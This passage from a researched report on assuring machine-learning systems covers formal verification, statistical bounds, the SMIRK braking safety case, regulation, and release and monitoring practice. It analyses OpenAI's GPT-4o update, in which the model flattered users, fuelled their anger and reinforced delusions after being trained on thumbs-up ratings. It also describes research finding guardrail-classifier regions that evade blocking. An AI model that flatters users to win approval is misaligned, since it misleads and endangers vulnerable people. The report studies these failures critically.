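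The proof shows only that the network would make the same decision after small changes, not that the decision is right. If this applicant doesn't qualify, the network has made a mistake and the proof still holds. Robustness is even undesirable when the legal income limit falls within the range, because the correct decision changes at the limit and a network that gives one answer throughout must be wrong on one side of it.

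### Why larger networks are harder

The hand proof used interval bound propagation, which carries the lowest and highest possible values forward from one step to the next. It is fast, but it loses track of how values depend on each other. Take another small network, whose single input x lies between −1 and 1:

h = max(0, x)

score = h − 0.5x + 0.1

h can be as low as 0 and −0.5x as low as −0.5, so the intervals allow a score of −0.4. But h is 0 only when x is zero or negative, and −0.5x reaches −0.5 only when x is 1. No input does both, and the true lowest score is 0.1. Loose bounds like these never produce a false proof, but they can leave a verifier unable to decide. Newer methods bound each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the unit's dependence on its input.

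Exact solvers avoid the looseness by considering cases. A unit of this kind either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Once a solver fixes which of the two each unit does, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods find its exact minimum. But the number of cases can double with each undecided unit, so ten units allow up to 1,024 combinations and fifty can allow more than 10^15.

Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking many cases by delaying the choice between them for as long as possible. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs and 300 units. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each proof.

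Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound. They first compute quick bounds, and if those cannot settle the problem, they split it in two and try again on each part. In the second example, the verifier would split at x = 0. When x is positive, h equals x and the score is 0.5x + 0.1. When x is negative, h is 0 and the score is −0.5x + 0.1. The score cannot fall below 0.1 in either case, so the verifier can easily prove each part even though its first attempt failed. On a real network, it may have to keep splitting the parts many times. It stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

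Larger networks take more computation to verify because they have more units to split on. Each layer can also make the bounds looser, so quick bounds settle fewer units. A wider range of inputs has a similar effect. Parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty, and a huge network can be manageable if the proof covers changes to only one pixel.

### What current verifiers can handle

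By early 2025 there were more than a dozen verifiers, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). In July 2026 the annual competition ranked 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. These are some of the networks in the competition:

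| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs each problem covers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | A box around a sentence and its rewordings |
| Advising aircraft to turn | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Recognising small pictures with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Every colour value shifted by up to 1/255 |
| Recognising objects indoors | 466,000–7.4 million | Tiny movements of the camera |
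| Recognising photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to one pixel, several or all of them |

The 94% does not measure how likely a product team is to succeed in verifying its own network. Nearly a third of the problems came from the set of tiny sentence classifiers. Participants voted on which sets to include, and the winning team had proposed several of those sets. Many of the ranges are also very small. In the indoor recognition problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a blind person would move a phone while photographing a room.

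*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for US National Science Foundation grantees and others in the field, makes a similar criticism. Researchers usually limit how much each pixel can change, but cameras in use must cope with rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

Researchers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but wider guarantees cost accuracy. They measure the result by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly after any small change. Ladner and colleagues report these figures for two networks of the same design, trained on the same collection of small pictures:

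| Largest change to each colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Even with up to 1,000 seconds for each picture, the verifier ran out of time on 658 of the first network's 10,000 test pictures.

Verifiers also have faults. The competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. A false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers already know the answer. Two of the problem sets exist partly to catch such errors. In the long term, the organisers want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

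A sound proof about a network's mathematics may not hold for the software that runs it. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and rounding can push a score near the decision boundary to the other side. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines tools that check the code itself, including its rounding.

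### Language models

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why language models are much harder to verify. Bounds become too loose to be useful as they pass through the many layers of a modern model. Text also has no equivalent of shifting every pixel slightly. Changing "eligible" to "ineligible" adds two letters and reverses the meaning, and two sentences with the same meaning may have no words in common.

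Researchers get around the second problem by working with the numbers into which a model converts text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. As far as they know, nobody had reported verifying a model of that size from end to end. But the changes they allowed were only about 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different piece of text, too small to change even one word. Their bounds for the whole model are also not strictly proven, because they rest partly on sampled estimates, which the researchers doubled for safety. For a version with 355 million parameters, the calculation took about 45 minutes per input. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has more than 20 times as many parameters.

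Kezins and colleagues instead verified only the last step of guardrail classifiers, which block harmful requests before a language model answers them. They passed 10,000 toxic texts through three classifiers, recorded the numbers that reached the last step and drew boxes around them. That step is mathematically simple enough that they could compute the lowest score in each box exactly. In every arrangement of boxes they tried, for all three classifiers, some points scored low enough to avoid being blocked.

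Kezins and colleagues call these points "safety holes", which overstates the evidence, because nobody can turn such a point back into text and there may be no text that produces it. The boxes also described toxicity poorly. In a separate check, a single box drawn for the classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of toxic texts not used to draw it.

A team that rents its model usually can't use any of these methods, because a verifier needs the model's parameters and most providers of leading models keep them secret.

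### Statistical guarantees

A team can still measure how often a rented model fails. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* how to bound the chance of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The team sends the prompt many times, counts the harmful replies, and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval, the range of failure rates reasonably compatible with that count. If 4 of 1,000 replies are harmful, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1%.

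If none of n replies is harmful, the lower end of the interval is zero and the upper end is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

which is about 0.37% for 1,000 replies. This is slightly higher than the 3/n bound for a clean test run, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

The calculation needs no knowledge of how the model works, but it makes several assumptions:

- **The replies are independent and come from the same settings.** In one example, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A guarantee measured at the lower temperature would not apply at the higher one.
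- **Whoever or whatever labels the replies is right.** An LLM judge's mistakes would distort the interval.
- **The prompts represent real use.** An interval for one prompt does not cover any other. To cover a product, a team has to draw prompts at random from those its users send, and the usual limit of a held-out test set applies if those prompts change.

*Science of Safe AI* says that probabilistic guarantees are more feasible than worst-case proofs for complex systems, but that they can miss rare events and are hard to combine with proofs about the ordinary software around a model. Even if a benefits program is proven to pay whatever the model approves, a small chance of a wrong approval still creates a small chance of a wrong payment.

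The two kinds of guarantee therefore leave different people unprotected. Local robustness protects only applicants close to the cases a team has verified, who may be a small share of all applicants. A statistical guarantee covers the whole population but allows some failures, which could all fall on one group.

### How much to try to prove

Some researchers want guarantees about what AI systems do in the world, not only about their outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, propose building systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is accurate. The guarantee can also be a limit on the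 probability of harm.

For an aircraft, the world model could be equations of motion and the specification a minimum distance from other aircraft. Passengers care whether the aircraft collides, so proving that it keeps this distance would be more useful than proving local robustness, which means that the network gives the same advice for similar measurements. Advocates of proofs, including Kezins and colleagues, also stress that a failed attack can rule out little.

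The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on the world model. For the rent-support tool, the model would have to describe how families, landlords and caseworkers respond to a wrong rejection, and nobody has equations for that. The workshop was not a debate about this proposal, but its participants raised several difficulties that apply to it. Proofs need assumptions about the environment, which may be false. Many properties people care about have no mathematical form. A system built for the worst case may be so cautious that it becomes less safe, as a car might if it braked hard for every shadow.

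These doubts deserve weight because people who build verifiers, including the leader of the α,β-CROWN team, took part in the workshop. Advocates can reply that AI will make proofs easier to produce, and vibecheck's second place is some evidence for this. That would help with aircraft, where engineers already have good equations, but it would do little for rent support until somebody could write down what the tool must not do to a family.

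*Science of Safe AI* also says that companies lack interest because safety is hard to turn into money and so gets less priority. This is plausible, but the report presents no evidence for it. Only two of the listed participants worked for companies, and the report uses the claim to argue for public funding of research like the participants' own.

Mink and colleagues' interviewees gave several reasons for leaving models undefended, such as clients who hadn't asked for protection. These reasons would probably discourage a team from seeking proofs too, since proofs, like defenses, take expertise and can reduce accuracy.

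### Engineers who know the methods

Engineers can also be enthusiastic about proofs and still find them impractical. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch about formal verification of systems in general, not neural networks. All 41 had at least some background in formal verification, and the researchers found them through company mailing lists and personal referrals, so they were probably keener on formal methods than their colleagues.

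| Question | Answer | Engineers (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Does formal verification make systems safer? | Definitely or very probably | 29 |
| Is it usable in real development? | At least probably | 34 |
| Is the notation easy to understand? | At least slightly hard | 18 |
| Is it easy to find specifications that contradict each other? | At least slightly hard | 30 |
| Would you use it if the notation were easier? | Definitely or very probably | 34 |

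Some had seen clear benefits from formal verification. A verification expert said that checking the logic that switches automated driving functions on and off had shown that even small designs could contain critical errors that ordinary testing would never have found. Others doubted that companies would keep using the method. One safety engineer thought it would very probably make systems safer but had "seen these ideas failing too many times in industry."

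The engineers' comments suggest that simpler notation would not be enough. Several said the method did not scale to large systems or cost too much for what it achieved. Others found it harder to turn informal requirements into precise ones than to read the notation. In one project, writing the model and specifications took a couple of hours and the check took seconds. One respondent said that anyone who could specify a formal model could also manage the notation.

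Ease of use may matter more to teams than the number of faults a tool finds. A systems engineer compared three programs that search code for defects. Many projects used the one that found the fewest, because it was extremely easy to use, even for people who knew nothing about formal methods. When Kaleeswaran and colleagues gave 13 engineers plain-language explanations of counterexamples, most found them quicker to understand than a verifier's raw output. The experiment had no control group, and the engineers saw the explanations second, after some practice.

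A team verifying a neural network would face the same problems of scale and cost. It might need less notation, because standard tools already express local robustness, but requirements would be harder to write. An automotive engineer can usually say when an airbag should inflate, but nobody can write a formula for whether a picture shows a kitchen. One Bosch architect recommended choosing the parts of a system that matter and checking those, rather than modelling the whole system. In a product with learned components, the best parts to check are small networks with a few measurable inputs, like those used to advise aircraft.

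## Justifying use without a formal guarantee

No one can formally prove that a network recognises pedestrians correctly, so teams that build one combine several weaker protections. They limit where the network may operate, add a runtime monitor, back the network up with ordinary code, keep a person ready to step in, and write an argument that links their safety claims to evidence.

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

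SMIRK, an emergency braking system built by Swedish researchers and companies, uses all five. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code and complete safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. Its radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary code calculates how soon the car would hit them. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. When it finds one, a monitor and a set of rules check the result before the car brakes.

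The SMIRK team identified two hazards. The car could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake hard for something else, which engineers call ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do nothing about ghost braking, so the team set a stricter limit on false detections. SMIRK may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but may make false detections within 80 metres in at most 0.1% of pictures.

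### A narrow domain

SMIRK is meant for use on a rural road in clear daylight, at a speed of at most 70 km/h, with no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian, who must be upright. These limits make thorough testing possible, but they exclude someone lying in the road or two people crossing together. The car also needs a monitor to detect when conditions fall outside these limits. An early version of the monitor examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and fog, but it could not pick out unfamiliar objects. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, so it may be worse at detecting nightfall.

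Describing a domain precisely enough to collect data for it is also difficult. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with ten people who work on safety-critical learned components, mostly for cars and telecommunications. Two were academics and the rest worked at five companies. The paper groups the difficulties they described into 17 kinds. Six interviewees said they had no requirements for how varied the data should be, or no way to tell when they had enough. One wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another pointed out that a requirement for pictures to "contain a road" doesn't specify what kind of road. Companies helped choose the interviewees, and a sample of ten is too small to show how common these problems are, but people in quite different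 jobs described them.

### A runtime monitor

SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress pictures and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, the monitor rejects the detection and the car does not brake. Engineers who had not developed the network tested it with and without the monitor:

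| Result | Network alone | With monitor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |

The network met the limit on false detections only with the monitor, which also made it miss almost 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. The human figures in the test pictures were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The road worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 pedestrians missed because of the monitor. None of the three figures used in training was a road worker, so the monitor probably treated his appearance as unfamiliar.

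All the extra misses were within 50 metres. If the road worker appeared in a third of the pictures at that range, as he did overall, the system missed him in about 8% of his pictures there, which is above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found that SMIRK met them. The car braked for the road worker in all eight simulated drives, but a system that failed in 8% of such encounters would pass eight independent trials about half the time. Even a single rejection can be serious, because SMIRK permanently ignores any object the monitor has rejected.

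One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees described the same trade-off, saying that a "second opinion" improved safety but reduced the share of real objects the system detected. Five interviewees had trouble deciding what a monitor should measure. Many models report a confidence score, but interviewees did not know how the score related to whether the model was right. Four could not see inside the model, in one case because the supplier kept the details secret. Monitors also need computing power, which is scarce in a car.

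One developer objected that relying so heavily on monitors means "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead." Heyn and colleagues agree and recommend setting safety requirements for both. SMIRK supports their recommendation, since its monitor can prevent ghost braking but cannot find a pedestrian the network has missed.

### A conventional backup

SMIRK's ordinary code has the same limitation. Its rules can reject an impossible detection, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, but cannot add one that was missed. The radar could be a true backup if the car braked for everything the radar detected, but then the car would also brake for traffic cones.

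Backups work better when engineers already have the right answers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied simplified versions of a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers had calculated the best advice for a fine grid of situations and stored it in a table. For the real system, even a heavily reduced table would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but current flight computers have only about 512 megabytes.

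The researchers replaced most of the table with a neural network, in three steps:

1. They trained a small network to reproduce the table's advice.
2. They ran it on every entry and recorded the ones it got wrong. The best designs got at least 97% right.
3. They stored the correct advice for the remaining entries in a much smaller table. In use, the computer looks there first and runs the network only if it finds nothing.

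The combined system gives the original advice at every point on the grid. The check does not cover situations between the points, and the system will reproduce any bad advice in the original table. Pedestrian detection has no such table, because nobody can list every street scene with its correct answer.

### A person who can step in

When SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver has to brake. At 70 km/h, a car four seconds from a stationary pedestrian is about 78 metres away. It needs roughly 24 metres to stop on a dry road, so the driver has about 2.8 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. An attentive driver can do that, but one who has come to trust the system and is looking at a phone may not. SMIRK gives no warning when it rejects a detection.

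Other reviewers have more time but may still miss mistakes. Five of the seven law students who would have certified the Catala team's tax program had missed its planted error, and most of the experienced practitioners who examined the room-recognition model needed prompting to consider hidden faults. Both groups were reviewing a program or a model. A caseworker who checks individual decisions might do better, or might get tired after checking many of them.

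Reviewers can also add mistakes. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A caseworker reviews them all, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions:

| | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tool's errors the caseworker misses | 10 |
| Correct decisions the caseworker overturns | about 48 |
| Total after review | about 58 |

This review increases the number of errors. If the caseworker wrongly overturned only 1% of correct decisions, about 20 errors would remain. Even if review adds errors, it may still be worthwhile if the caseworker's mistakes are mostly wrong approvals, which harm applicants less than wrong denials do. A team can check whether this is so by mixing cases with known answers into the caseworker's ordinary work.

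People and models may find the same cases difficult. A pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk is hard for both a camera and a driver to see, so multiplying their separate error rates would make the two together look safer than they are.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It wants applicants to show that the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, and to explain how they will handle alerts, overrides and training. A team that believes a person makes up for a missing guarantee therefore has to test that belief, like any other claim about its system.

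### A written safety argument

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. It starts with a broad claim and breaks it down into smaller claims until each has evidence. SMIRK's main claim is that the car brakes if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. One supporting claim is that the network misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and the evidence for it is the independent test. Even for this simple system, the method the team followed required 34 documents and other items of evidence.

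Writing the argument down lets other people criticize it and find problems such as the one with the road worker. But it doesn't establish that the team chose the right claims. SMIRK's argument has no claim specifically about failing to detect road workers, and it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Its evidence comes from a simulator where the only objects besides pedestrians were simple shapes such as cones and boxes, which provides little evidence of how the system would respond to deer or cyclists.

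Safety standards give limited help. Five of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees said the standards their companies used did not suit learned components. One explained that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software, where it prescribes a development process instead.

A safety case also goes out of date. Between March and June 2025, Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who worked on perception systems for vehicles. Their paper, *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), reports that teams retrained models and replaced sensors faster than they updated requirements, risk analyses and tests. A new camera, for example, can require engineers to recalibrate the software that combines its pictures with radar data. If they postpone this, the evidence no longer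 matches the car. One engineer said that new tools and methods changed the risk scores, so the team had to revise its testing strategy. The study did not measure how often outdated evidence led to a failure.

Companies can also be afraid to sign such an argument. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners "highly reluctant" to put their names on anything that might imply liability. To keep the project going, the team removed most of the information about who contributed what, added disclaimers, and accepted that this weakened the work.

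### Who has to see the evidence

Web and app developers mostly have to justify their software to clients or colleagues, such as Microsoft's internal safety board. Many teams that build agents compare versions on live users, which is reasonable when a bad version only wastes someone's time and the team can replace it the same afternoon. It isn't reasonable for a braking system, because a fault can kill someone before anybody reports it.

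Aircraft makers have to convince a government agency before anyone flies. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that this is difficult for learned components because existing certification relies on tracing code back to requirements, and a trained model's behaviour is not written in traceable lines of code.

Safety engineers do not necessarily know better than app developers what score is good enough. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees asked what score was needed to be sure of a correct classification, and the Hangzhou developers similarly complained about targets that a manager had simply chosen. But safety engineers have to write the number down and defend it to an outsider. Some software outside these industries, such as a tool that decides on rent support, could benefit from the same scrutiny.

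In aviation, most of the rules for learned components are still proposals. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a third version of its guidance in June 2026. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently checks its outputs. According to Christensen and colleagues, developers have fitted some learned components into conventional assurance processes up to level C, the middle of aviation's five grades, but more critical functions need new methods.

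Rules for driverless cars have moved faster. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for them, with support from China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, among others. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it on the road. Japan's representative explained, in a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs, that the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. The international motoring federation (FIA) welcomed the regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology. The regulations would not cover a system like SMIRK, which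 only assists a driver.

American rules for AI medical devices are partly settled. In August 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on plans that let manufacturers describe future changes to a device's AI software in advance. Its broader guidance on AI devices, drafted in January 2025, was still unfinished in October 2026, when the agency made it a priority for the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). For devices that use generative AI, the agency had published only a discussion paper, in August 2026, which sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that badly calibrated rules could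 delay patients' access to useful tools.

### Whether use should wait for a guarantee

The case for waiting for a formal guarantee is that tests cannot rule out rare disasters, and that people other than the developers bear the risk. A learned component can also repeat the same mistake wherever it is used. A network that overlooks road workers endangers them everywhere the car is sold, while a driver who does so endangers only those on one route.

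The usual argument for using software without a formal guarantee is that human decision-makers offer none either. Drivers miss pedestrians, and judges disagreed with one another in all 500 of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's cases. Keeping people in charge until software is perfect also harms people, and EASA says that some AI applications bring safety benefits that conventional methods could not. The UN regulations use the same comparison with humans, requiring a driverless car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

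The reply is a good argument against demanding proof, but it doesn't show that any particular system is good enough. Amsterdam compared its model with caseworkers, found it no better and dropped it. The comparison may be impossible before release if the harm is rare. Suppose competent drivers kill someone once in every 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its car is no worse, and a major software update could make much of that evidence obsolete. This is a strong reason for the UN regulations to require monitoring after release, but it also means the first passengers and pedestrians take part in the test.

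The right comparison also depends on whether the software assists a person or replaces one. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver is no worse off than in a car without it, so a 7% miss rate can be acceptable as long as ghost braking is rare and drivers stay alert. The same miss rate would be unacceptable in a driverless car, because nobody else is there to brake. Averages can also hide harm to particular groups, since a driverless car could kill fewer people overall than human drivers do but more road workers.

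## Deciding to release, monitor and withdraw

If a driverless car's first passengers are part of its testing, somebody has to decide when that test can start and what would end it. Teams that make less dangerous software face the same decisions. They need a standard for release, evidence of whether the software meets it, and a person with the authority to block the release. After the launch, they need to know what to monitor and how to withdraw the product.

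### Who can stop a launch

The people who set the standard for releasing a product usually work for the company that wants to release it. In Hangzhou, a business manager sometimes picked the target score, and at Microsoft, an internal safety board had to approve each feature built on a language model. Amsterdam published what its welfare model was supposed to achieve before the pilot ended, which made it harder to redefine success afterwards.

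The US government has begun to intervene in the release of the most capable models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, to leave time for assessments of its capabilities. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns that they could be useful in cyberattacks.

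A team may also run tests that cannot block a launch. In early 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used the results mainly to track its progress. An update in April had a fault that none of the blocking tests covered.

### OpenAI's sycophancy release

The update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch:

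| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts, which staff called "vibe checks" | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

The fault probably came from training. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them using signals such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

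Giving users' ratings more weight can tip a model towards flattery. Suppose, for illustration, that a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 10% of the total score, the frank reply scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.63. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, with 0.72 against 0.64. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

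OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model. But nobody had told the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether to release an update that had scored well but made a few people uneasy. It launched the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

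The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so the update reached many people even in those few days.

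OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the later one, which included these promises, to a good post-mortem after a service outage. The later explanation is still the company's own account, and it doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises.

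The episode supports the claim that vibe checks can pick up faults that no metric covers. It gives weaker support for letting testers' unease block a launch, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they usually did, this rule would block most good updates. OpenAI could have held this update for a few days while someone worked out what felt wrong and wrote a test for it, and it gives no reason why the update could not wait.

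### Learning from the public

OpenAI argues that no set of tests will catch everything, and that real use reveals subtle problems and what matters most to users. For example, by 2025 far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and the company had not made that use a main focus of its safety work. A staged release, which starts with a few users and adds more as results come in, lets a team learn about these problems and uses while a mistake still affects relatively few people.

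Small trials often miss rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a trial of 3,000 conversations has only a 26% chance of including one. After release, ten million conversations would include about 1,000 that go badly wrong.

Enlarging OpenAI's trial might not have helped, however. The company judged the trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery could improve. More users would have made these measurements more precise without correcting for the effect of flattery.

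The main objection to learning this way is that the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it. OpenAI had not announced the April update, so most users could not have known that their chatbot had changed. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary, cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It says the update made matters much worse, but that the pattern was older and nobody knew how often it happened. These anecdotes can't measure the damage the update did, but they suggest that the people most at risk may be the least able to recognise a fault and report it.

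Testing software on volunteers deals with consent but makes the results less representative, because volunteers may be more sceptical of its answers than someone who turns to it in a crisis. People who are affected by the software but never use it can't volunteer at all. Staged release is easiest to defend when early mistakes are small, reversible and quickly visible to the team. A writing assistant often meets those conditions, but a tool that rejects applications for rent support does not, since a family could lose its home before an appeal succeeds.

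### Rolling out an ordinary product

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who kept machine learning components running in products such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and financial software for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). The engineers repeatedly collected and labelled data, tried improvements, evaluated them over several stages of deployment, and watched for drops in performance. A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), reports that the work after deployment was harder to automate than the earlier stages, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Keeping a model running took repeated manual effort by whole teams.

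The first version of that study appeared two months before ChatGPT, but newer interviews suggest the manual work has continued. Most of the agent teams Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 relied on live use rather than a fixed set of tests.

A city could introduce its rent-support tool in stages. At first the tool would run in the background while caseworkers make every decision, and the team would compare the tool's answers with theirs. This is often called shadow mode, and it exposes applicants to no new risk. The tool could then handle 1% of applications, then 10%, and before each stage the team would decide which results would stop the expansion. The team can't learn in shadow mode how applicants respond to the tool's letters or whether caseworkers start trusting the tool too much, so the team would have to watch for both in the later stages.

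### Drift

A model can get worse after release without changing at all. Engineers call this drift, and it has two common causes.

**The mix of cases changes.** The rent-support tool was right for 97% of native speakers and 77% of other applicants, or 95% overall. If non-native speakers rise from a tenth of applicants to three-tenths, overall accuracy falls to 91%:

0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 77% = 91%

The tool is as accurate for each group as before, but it now makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

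The correct decision on an application can change after the tool is released. If the council raises the income limit for rent support, the tool will reject some people who have just become eligible. Their applications may look like last month's, so a program that monitors only the inputs will not detect these errors.

Input monitoring is popular because it is quick and needs no labels. Measuring accuracy requires correct answers, which may arrive only when an applicant wins an appeal. Appeals are also a biased sample, since people who can't read the rejection letter are less likely to appeal. A city can get better evidence by having caseworkers recheck randomly chosen decisions, but a rise in errors may take weeks to detect this way. If they recheck 50 decisions a week, they should find two or three errors when the error rate is 5% and four or five when it is 9%, a difference that could easily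 be due to chance. After eight weeks the totals would be about 20 and 36, which is much harder to attribute to chance. By then, a tool handling 1,000 applications a week would have made about 320 more mistakes at the 9% rate than at 5%.

### Alerts and rollback

An alert tells staff when a measurement crosses a limit. Lowering the limit catches more faults but produces more false alarms. Checking more measurements also produces more false alarms. If a team checks 20 independent measurements every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will have at least one false alarm on 18% of days, or more than once a week. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong may stop investigating alerts. One remedy is to send urgent alerts only for measurements that require a specific action, such as pausing all rejections, and to review the rest once a week.

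A rollback restores an earlier version. To do this, the team has to keep that version, its settings and the code that prepares its inputs, and practise switching back. If the team rents its model, the provider may already have retired the old version. Rollback also can't fix drift caused by a new income limit, because the earlier model learned the old limit too. The safer fallback for rent support is to send every case to a caseworker until the tool is fixed.

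Restoring the old version doesn't reverse the decisions the new one has already made. The city would have to find everyone the faulty version rejected and reopen their cases. It can do this only if it recorded which version decided each case. If an agent has sent emails or deleted files, those actions may be impossible to undo.

### Less time for safety tests

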